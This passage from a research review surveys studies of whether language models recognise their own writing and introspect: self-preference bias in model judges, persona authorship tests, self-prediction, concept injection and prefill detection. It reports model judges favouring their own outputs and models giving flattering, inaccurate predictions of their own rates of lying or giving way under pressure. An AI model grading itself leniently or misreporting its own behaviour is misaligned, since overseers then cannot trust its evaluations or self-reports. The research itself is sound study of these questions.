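The newest models do much better on prose. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, and asked frontier models who had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both named the right company for 98 per cent of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies, accuracy was at most 35 per cent. Both models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues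 suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output.

This is a large change from the near-chance guesses that Bai and colleagues recorded a year earlier, but the tests differ. Naming a company is easier than naming a version, and the prompt made the models list and weigh evidence from the text before answering. The models have probably improved too. In a related task, models judged whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had supplied its wording. GPT-4o got both right for 27 per cent of documents in 2024, while Claude Fable 5.2 got both right for 91 per cent.

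A model can answer the question "who wrote this?" without any sense of being the author. Claude Opus 5.5 might recognise an Anthropic text much as it recognises a novelist's. Desai and colleagues found that the models' success with human authors depended heavily on how much of an author's writing they had probably seen. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of stories by authors it reported knowing well, and of under 2 per cent of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. A newly trained model can't have been trained on its own published output during pre-training, though it has probably been trained on its predecessors'. From those texts it would learn to recognise its company's style, and it would conclude "I wrote this" only by also using the fact that it belongs to the same company.

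A model may also struggle to identify who wrote a message in its current conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models by asking who had written the message before the question, with the assistant, the user and the system as possible answers. It counted a model as recognising its own messages if the model answered "you" for them at least 10 percentage points more often than for the user's or the system's messages. Only seven models met this modest standard.

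### Preference for one's own text

Developers often use models to grade the output of other models, but Panickssery and colleagues found that a model can favour its own output. After further training on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90 per cent of the time. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models that the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

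A model may favour its own text for reasons other than recognising it. Training teaches a model to write what its developers reward, and the same network then does the judging, so it will tend to agree with its own choices even without recognising them as its own. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed another cause, that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity.

Panickssery and colleagues tried to separate these causes by labelling each summary with its author and then swapping the labels. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. Their preferences did not clearly change on the other collection, and Llama 2's did not clearly change on either. The results show that a model can favour a text because it is labelled with the model's name, but not that a model favours unlabelled text because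 it infers that it wrote it.

Later studies agree that the bias often exists but disagree about its cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, so the bias can't be explained by the answer being better. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, though we would expect it to grow if it depended on knowing the author.

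*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested familiarity and recognition as explanations for why judges favour their own outputs, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when they do. Among the least surprising outputs, where the judge's own text and others' should have been about equally familiar, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions. On the programming problems, it was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly recognised as their own. These results favour recognition, although judges may also find it easier to recognise the outputs that best fit their taste.

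Two other experiments removed most of the style from the texts. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judges evaluated models' selections, which contained no prose style to recognise. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found no significant self-preference, but it reappeared when they labelled selections as the judge's own or another's. Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of self-preference in code, Claude Haiku's, which disappeared when they stripped the style from the solutions.

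A model may therefore grade its own poem leniently without recognising that it wrote the poem. Hiding the author's name won't make the model impartial as long as the style remains.

### Characters judging one another's summaries

If a model's ability to recognise its own text belongs to the Assistant, it should change when the model plays someone else. Asvin G. (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. The model played 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and wrote a one-sentence summary of each of 30 news articles as each character. Each character then read the summaries and answered whether "Me" or "Someone else" had written them. The default Assistant also judged the summaries, giving a table of 23 judges by 22 writers in which each entry is the average probability of the answer "Me".

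The Assistant gave its own summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. It gave the librarian's summaries 0.89 and the pirate's 0.05. Human summaries and famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence received probabilities close to zero.

Two of these results count against simple explanations of how the model recognises its own text. Famous texts are highly predictable to Llama because it has memorised them, yet it denies having written them, so it isn't just claiming any text that is predictable to it. It also claims summaries by its own base model about as confidently as its own, so it isn't picking out only what the Assistant wrote. When the Assistant's summaries were sampled at a temperature of 2.5 or more, which makes the word choice erratic, the model's confidence that it had written them collapsed, and it mostly didn't claim them.

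Each character was more likely than any other to claim its own summaries, with an average probability of 0.78. Characters close to the Assistant, such as the librarian, professor and robot, tended to claim one another's summaries, as did flamboyant characters, such as the pirate, dragon and wizard. Claims across the two groups were rare. The flamboyant characters' claims on one another were lopsided. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. The dragon claimed the poet's with a probability of 0.96, and the poet claimed the dragon's with 0.18.

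G. measured the model's average uncertainty about each next token as it read a summary in the role of the Assistant, then subtracted its average uncertainty when reading the same summary in the role of the character who wrote it. When the Assistant was the judge, the larger this difference, the less often it claimed to have written the summary, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. The distance between the model's internal states in the two roles predicted these claims about equally well.

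For the other judges, the same comparison between the judge's uncertainty and the writer's works for characters close to the Assistant but fails for flamboyant ones. For those, G. found that the best predictor was how much more certain the model is when it reads the text as the judge than when it reads it as the Assistant.

This could make the claims lopsided, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose that on the dragon's summaries the model's uncertainty is 2.0 nats as the Assistant, 1.4 as the pirate and 1.0 as the dragon. On the pirate's summaries it is 1.5 as the Assistant, 1.4 as the dragon and 1.0 as the pirate. If each judge compared itself with the true writer, it would be 0.4 nats worse, and both would deny authorship. If each compared itself with the Assistant instead, the pirate would be 0.6 nats better on the dragon's text and would claim it. The dragon would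 be only 0.1 nats better on the pirate's text and mostly wouldn't claim it.

G. replaced the Assistant with each of the other characters as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight most flamboyant judges, the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates, and no other character did as well overall. For judges close to the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. These judges' claims didn't follow a comparison with the base model either, which ranked between 11th and 19th. One might have expected them to if the Assistant were a character contrasted with the typical text that the simulator can produce.

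G. interprets the pattern as a likelihood-ratio test in which the alternative author is always the Assistant. An instruction to play a pirate shifts the model's internal state away from the Assistant's, so the model can recover the Assistant by undoing the shift. It can't recover the dragon this way, because nothing in the prompt describes one. A model playing the pirate therefore compares the pirate with the Assistant even when the dragon wrote the text, and the dragon's prose is much closer to a pirate's than to an Assistant's.

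G. calls this interpretation speculative, and the support for it is moderate. When G. predicted the claims of a judge left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.47 with the judge's actual claims, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. A simpler possibility is that flamboyant characters claim whatever sounds unlike an assistant, without comparing two possible authors. The data come from one model and one-sentence news summaries, and a one-line instruction created each character.

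Experiments on the model's internal states complicate the idea that it weighs the evidence in the text. G. shifted the states towards those associated with low uncertainty and measured the probability that the Assistant would answer "Me" for 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. Shifting the states of every token raised this probability to 0.99 for both groups, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 0.05. Shifting only the states of the tokens before the summary raised it from 0.16 to 0.71 for human summaries, although the summary itself was unchanged. Shifting only the states of the summary's own tokens, in either direction, made the model deny writing its own summaries. G. suggests that the model's answer uses a running average over the context. If so, the model could answer differently about the same text depending on what came before it.

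### Itself or an Assistant-like style

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mistakes suggest that it recognises a style. It labels text in that style as its own even when its base model or a librarian wrote it, and it stops recognising its own summaries when random sampling disrupts the style. When Ackerman and Panickssery equalised text lengths, the model could distinguish assistants' writing from people's but could barely distinguish its own from other assistants'. Similarly, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit AI assistants in general about as well as they fit the model giving the description.

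G. also found that Llama recognises famous human authors from a few snippets, and that it seems to do so partly with the same mechanism it uses to recognise its own text, at the same layers and token positions. Recognising its own text may therefore be one case of recognising authors, with the Assistant as an especially familiar one.

Recognising text by its style could still count as self-recognition, since people identify their own old, unsigned notes by the handwriting and phrasing. But people can also tell their handwriting from their sister's. Most of the models did badly at the equivalent task of telling their own text from that of a similar assistant.

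*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of self-knowledge, tests separately whether a model can tell two writers apart and whether it knows which one is itself. The model continues the opening of a human text, and the experimenter pairs its version with the human one. In one task, the model has to say which of the two writers it is. In the other, it sees such a pair and then a new pair by the same two writers, and has to match the new texts to the writers. A model that can do the second task but not the first has noticed the difference in style without connecting either style to itself. The base version of Llama-3-8B showed much the same pattern with length, noticing that the two writers' texts differed in length but mostly not connecting either length to itself.

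In the entropy experiments by G. and Lindsey, each of five assistants made its most certain predictions when reading its own answers, even though all five wrote in an assistant's style. A model's predictions can therefore distinguish its text from its peers', at least when the models are large, but when asked whether it wrote a text, the model relies on cruder clues such as length, polish and tone. Some models seem to compare what they had intended to write with what the text contains when an experimenter has prefilled their answer, and Lindsey suggests that this comparison might also explain how they recognise their own writing.

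## Do self-reports draw on anything that a reader of the text lacks?

GPT-4 admitted that its poem rhymed, but anyone who read the poem could have said so. To test whether a model can do more than this, an experimenter needs a question that the text doesn't answer and a second predictor that has only public information. If the model answers better than the second predictor, it is using something that predictor lacks. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of predictor.

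### Predicting one's own answers

An experimenter can ask about an answer before the model has written it. Binder and colleagues gave models an unfinished phrase, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of their continuation would be. A model that would have written "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the phrase alone in a separate session to see what it wrote.

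Without extra training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Llama 70B's from 26.4 to 48.5 per cent.

The rival was a second model trained on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's answers only 31.8 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted its own 48.5 per cent of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers 36.6 per cent of the time, against GPT-4o's 49.4. General skill at prediction can't explain the gap, since each model had the advantage when predicting its own answers. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting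 Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception and beat its rivals at predicting its own answers by only 0.8 percentage points.

The models' calibration also suggests that they weren't just remembering their training examples, which recorded only each model's most likely answer and not how often it would have said something else. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. When predicting the second character of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 0.7 and "e" a probability of 0.3. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average calibration error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the rival's error was 21.3.

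The researchers also trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how GPT-4o answered, and its predictions of its own answers shifted too, although the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent of the time.

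Binder and colleagues suspect that the network works out its answer internally and then reads the property off it. That would explain why the models failed on questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since the network probably can't simulate a long answer in a single pass. The models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, meaning whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Whether a whole poem will rhyme is also a question about a long answer, so these results give little reason to think that GPT-4 could have foreseen its rhymes in this way.

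The models' self-reports drew on information that another predictor lacked, even though it had thousands of their past answers. That information was only about a short future output. A model can correctly predict that the second character of its answer would be "u" without explaining why it would write "Fuji".

### The choice of rival

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a much stricter comparison. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where an experimenter can measure a model's knowledge directly from its probabilities. A model that knows a grammatical rule should give a sentence that follows the rule a higher probability than a similar sentence that breaks it. They compared these probabilities with the model's replies to questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They counted a model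 as introspecting only if its replies predicted its own probabilities better than the replies of another model with nearly identical knowledge did.

Resemblance between models can look like private access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's replies correlate at 0.60 with its own probabilities, 0.59 with those of a close relative and 0.40 with those of an unrelated model. Nearly all of the model's apparent advantage over the unrelated model then comes from resemblance. The study found roughly this pattern. As Lindsey summarises it, models predict other models better the more similar they are, and being the same model gives no additional advantage.

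The objection applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o because they aren't closely related. A model very similar to Llama and trained on its answers might have predicted them as well as Llama did. But the more closely a model resembles Llama, the more of Llama's private information it shares, and an exact copy would always predict equally well. So if a close relative matches a model's predictions about itself, this shows that the model's self-reports reflect knowledge the two share, not that an ordinary reader could have produced them. Lindsey takes a middle position, arguing that models do predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require them to be aware of their own processing.

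Song and colleagues found that models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than other models did. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and each judged whether its own temperature was high or low. All four then judged sentences written at low or high temperatures, including those by other models. No model did better than chance. Their answers followed the style of the sentence, which any reader can see.

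In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar made the most extensive comparison of rivals. They used nine benchmarks of behaviour such as lying under pressure, discriminating between demographic groups and exploiting flaws in a test. They tested twelve systems, counting three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) twice, with and without reasoning. In one benchmark, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model scored well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it abandoned correct answers more often. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

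| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact test questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
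| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

In the other rows, the same model does just as well when the question isn't about itself, and an outsider with its record does better, so the 0.24 is little evidence of self-knowledge even though it beats guessing. A model's answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Asking a model about itself mostly made its answer more flattering. On benchmarks where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general, and models given the exact questions estimated it 9 points below.

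A negative result means little if all models behave alike, since then there's nothing private for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the behaviour was specific to each model as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models', and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If c is 0.90 and r is 0.88, the share is about 0.04, which was their estimate for a benchmark of which subjects a model finds hard. For benchmarks that test whether an AI agent follows a company's policies, the share was as high as 0.97. On these, models still predicted themselves badly even when they had the exact questions, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22. The test wasn't entirely fair, though, because the models saw only the start of what would be a long interaction.

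After the researchers removed what other models' behaviour could predict, answers from models that had seen the exact questions still added a small correlation of 0.12. Most of this came from the benchmarks on discrimination and on giving way under pressure. It may reflect self-knowledge, or just a better reading of the questions than the other models' average provides. The frontier models' descriptions of themselves weren't detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

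These results can be reconciled with those of Binder and colleagues, whose training method Blandfort and Pawar also tried on four models. The training taught the models to predict narrow facts about themselves but also changed their behaviour, so some predictions described the model as it had been before training. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the type of fact matters. The network computes the second character of an answer when it computes the answer, and training can connect a report to that computation. But how often the network gives way on questions about law is a pattern across many runs, which no single run computes.

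Lindsey describes two studies in which models did report general tendencies. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, without telling them that the choices were risky, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to weigh the features of its options in randomly chosen proportions, and it could state those proportions without seeing any of its own choices. Someone who saw only the question could not have given these answers, but someone who had also read the training examples could have worked them out. The answers therefore don't count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes facts that follow from the training data.

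### Injected concepts

Lindsey kept the text the same and changed the model's internal state while it read. A reader who sees only the text would give the same answer in both cases, so if the model's report changes, the change in its state must have caused it. This method doesn't require comparing the model with another reader.

He recorded the state of a Claude model just before it answered a request to tell him about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average state for requests about other words. The difference is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the word's concept. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, he added the vector to the model's state, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of its answer.

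A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent. At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials across 50 concepts. None of the production models claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection. With a weak injection, the model usually reported nothing, and with a very strong one it often lost coherence. In one trial where Lindsey injected "ocean", the model added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected anything.

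These numbers make a positive report much more informative than a denial. Suppose the experimenter injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model denies noticing anything in all of the 80 per cent of injected trials where it fails to detect the concept. A correct report is then almost certainly genuine. A denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent (0.4 / 0.9), so it is weak evidence that nothing unusual happened.

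Lindsey tested whether injections just make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, and found that they didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no". He also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought so that it can talk about the concept. When told to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials. Telling the model what to look for made more difference. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

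Base models had no net ability to detect injected thoughts, because they often claimed to detect one when there was none. Some models that Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals also gave many false alarms. Geiping cites Macar and colleagues (2026), who found that direct preference optimisation can produce this kind of awareness, even when the training data are unrelated to injected states.

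Other researchers have confirmed that models detect injections, and some have questioned what this shows. Geiping lists Lederman and Mahowald (2026) among those who found the effect, and cites evidence that smaller models can detect an injection without reporting it. One objection is that a model might report an alteration whenever the numbers in a state grow too large, a simple rule that Singh and colleagues describe.

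The simplest version of this rule, based on size alone, doesn't fit Lindsey's results well because it would treat random vectors and concept vectors alike. The model didn't detect random vectors until he made them as large as a concept vector injected at four times the usual strength, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. A detector tuned to unusual activity in particular directions would fit better, and Lindsey proposes one as a possible mechanism. Singh and colleagues would probably not call that introspection either.

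Naming the concept is less remarkable than noticing it, because a concept vector tends to make a model talk about that concept anyway. When the vectors were random, the model named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up.

There is good evidence that some of Opus 4.1's reports depend on internal states that no reader of the text can see. But an experimenter had created these states, and the model reported them while they were still present, whereas Jang asked GPT-4 about something it had already written.

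### The inserted word

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell an output they intended from one they didn't. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

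A reader of the transcript could have given this answer, since "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey ran the same conversation again and added the vector for "bread" to the model's states while it read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. This time the model said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason the word had come to mind. In one of his two examples, the reason was so strange that the model then withdrew it.

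He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to count how often the model disowned the word. The model did so significantly less often when he injected the matching concept in a range of layers just past the middle of the network. Injecting the same concept after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not erased what it had read. To compare models, he measured the drop against trials with no injection or with an unrelated concept, whichever led the model to disown the word less often. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest drops, and many of the other Claude models had smaller ones.

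The text was identical with and without the injection, so a reader's verdict would not have changed. The model's verdict did change, because it partly relied on what it had computed before the word appeared. When the model answers whether it meant to say the word, it makes a claim about whether its own prediction produced the word. In the trials with an injection, this claim was false, since Lindsey had chosen the word in both cases. The false claim is still evidence that the model relied on its earlier computation, because its answer changed when the injection altered that computation.

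No earlier train of thought led the model to "bread", so it must have invented its explanation to fit the word. A model may therefore accurately report that it expected a word but make up the reason. GPT-4 also gave a reason when it said it had mistaken the river-crossing puzzle for the classic one, and we can't tell from the transcript whether that reason was accurate or only plausible.

Another possibility is that the injection changed how the model understood the sentence. The states at the sentence contain the model's understanding of it as well as its prediction of the next word. Adding "bread" to them might make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" would be a natural reply. The model could then reach its new verdict by working out what fits this altered reading, without consulting any stored intention. The copying test shows that the words survived the injection, but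 not that the model still took them to mean the same thing.

### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They told the model there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, then asked it to answer a question, analyse its answer and judge whether researchers had written that beginning. For each of eight topics, they used an open request, such as "Think of a food", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". The two requests had the same number of tokens, so they could replace the keys and values the model had stored while reading one with those from the other, without changing the visible text.

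They first let the model answer the open request freely, and it correctly said that nobody had prefilled its answer. When they replaced the stored states with those from the specific request, it said that someone had prefilled it. This happened in all eight topics for at least one of the swap points they tried, and in five when they made the swap from the first token of the answer.

They then tried to make the model miss a real prefill. They began its answer to "Think of a food" with words such as "Haggis is" and prefilled answers on other topics in the same way. In five topics, short prefills reliably led the model to say that its answer had been prefilled, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the stored states from the matching specific request reduced this probability to below 0.01 in four of the topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

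The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the analysis began. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when the verdict requires it. To test whether the comparison used the model's record of surprise, they split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions of the internal state that represent surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect.

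A model's greater confidence on its own text and its stated judgement about a prefill therefore depend on different mechanisms. This may be why models can be more confident on their own text and still do poorly when asked whether they wrote it.

Someone who could see only the transcript would have had no reason to change their verdict after the swap, so the model's verdict depended on the stored states. It is less clear that those states held an intention, because the stored states for "Describe haggis" also contain the request itself. A person shown that request with an answer about pizza would also suspect that something was wrong, but not if the answer began "Haggis is". The model could have produced all the results just by checking whether its answer fitted the question in its stored states after the swap. Asvin G. and Lindsey go further, concluding that the model stores its commitment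 to a topic in its states at the user's question. The test with "bread" gives somewhat better evidence for a stored intention, because the model could still copy out the sentence it had read.

The written analyses don't settle the question either. In one case of a real prefill, Llama wrote that its first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Its instructions were to look for abrupt changes of style and for phrasing it wouldn't naturally use. But the researchers could reverse the verdict without changing a word of the answer, so the answer's style didn't determine the verdict. As with "bread", the model's verdict and its explanation seem to have different sources.

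### Training models to report their own processing

The injection and swapping experiments tested what models can do without special training, but Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own processing. Most of these experiments used LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model that sends each token to some of its many experts. After an ordinary exchange, the experimenter asked the model questions such as which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat".

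Blandfort and Pawar found that teaching a model about itself also changes it. The same problem arose here, because the training changed which experts the tokens went to. Geiping therefore recomputed the correct answer each time, in the same run of the network that the training was adjusting. By the end of training, the models mostly gave the current answer to questions whose correct answer had changed.

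An outsider could also have answered by learning which expert usually handles "cat". Geiping kept a running table of the most common answer for each word and question, and gave an example only a tenth of the usual weight when the table's answer was correct. The training therefore mainly rewarded answers that couldn't be predicted from the word alone.

The models learnt to report the top-ranked expert, other words they had given a high probability, the entropy of their predictions, and the network's top word prediction partway through its layers. They didn't learn to report how much of the routing weight the top expert had received. Training didn't noticeably harm their general abilities, and they could still answer when the question came several turns later or was about one of their own earlier reports. The method also worked to some extent on other models, including one with 256 experts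 in each layer, where a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

The strictest test used cases in which the text stayed the same but rounding differences changed which of two nearly tied experts ranked first. The trained model named one of the two but could only guess which had ranked first. Geiping also changed the routing artificially. The reports were still better than chance in most versions of this test, but not when a random expert replaced the top one.

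This suggests that the reports mostly describe which expert the network would normally choose for that word in that context. A reader without the network couldn't work this out, so the reports contain private information. But a model can give them without detecting what happened in a particular run, and a person with a copy of the network could give them too. The reports also describe only a process. Knowing which expert handled "cat" doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

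Reports of probabilities are more relevant to Jang's poem. A model that could state the probability it had given to "sigh" could say whether the rhyme was likely or a chance result of sampling, which the poem itself can't show. But Geiping's models had to learn to give such answers through training in which every answer could be checked, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 had learnt to do so in 2023.

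Perez and Long proposed in 2023 that training models on self-reports researchers can check might also make them more reliable on questions researchers can't check. The evidence so far is slight. After training, Geiping's models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on questions about hypothetical sentences, but their honesty and truthfulness stayed broadly the same.
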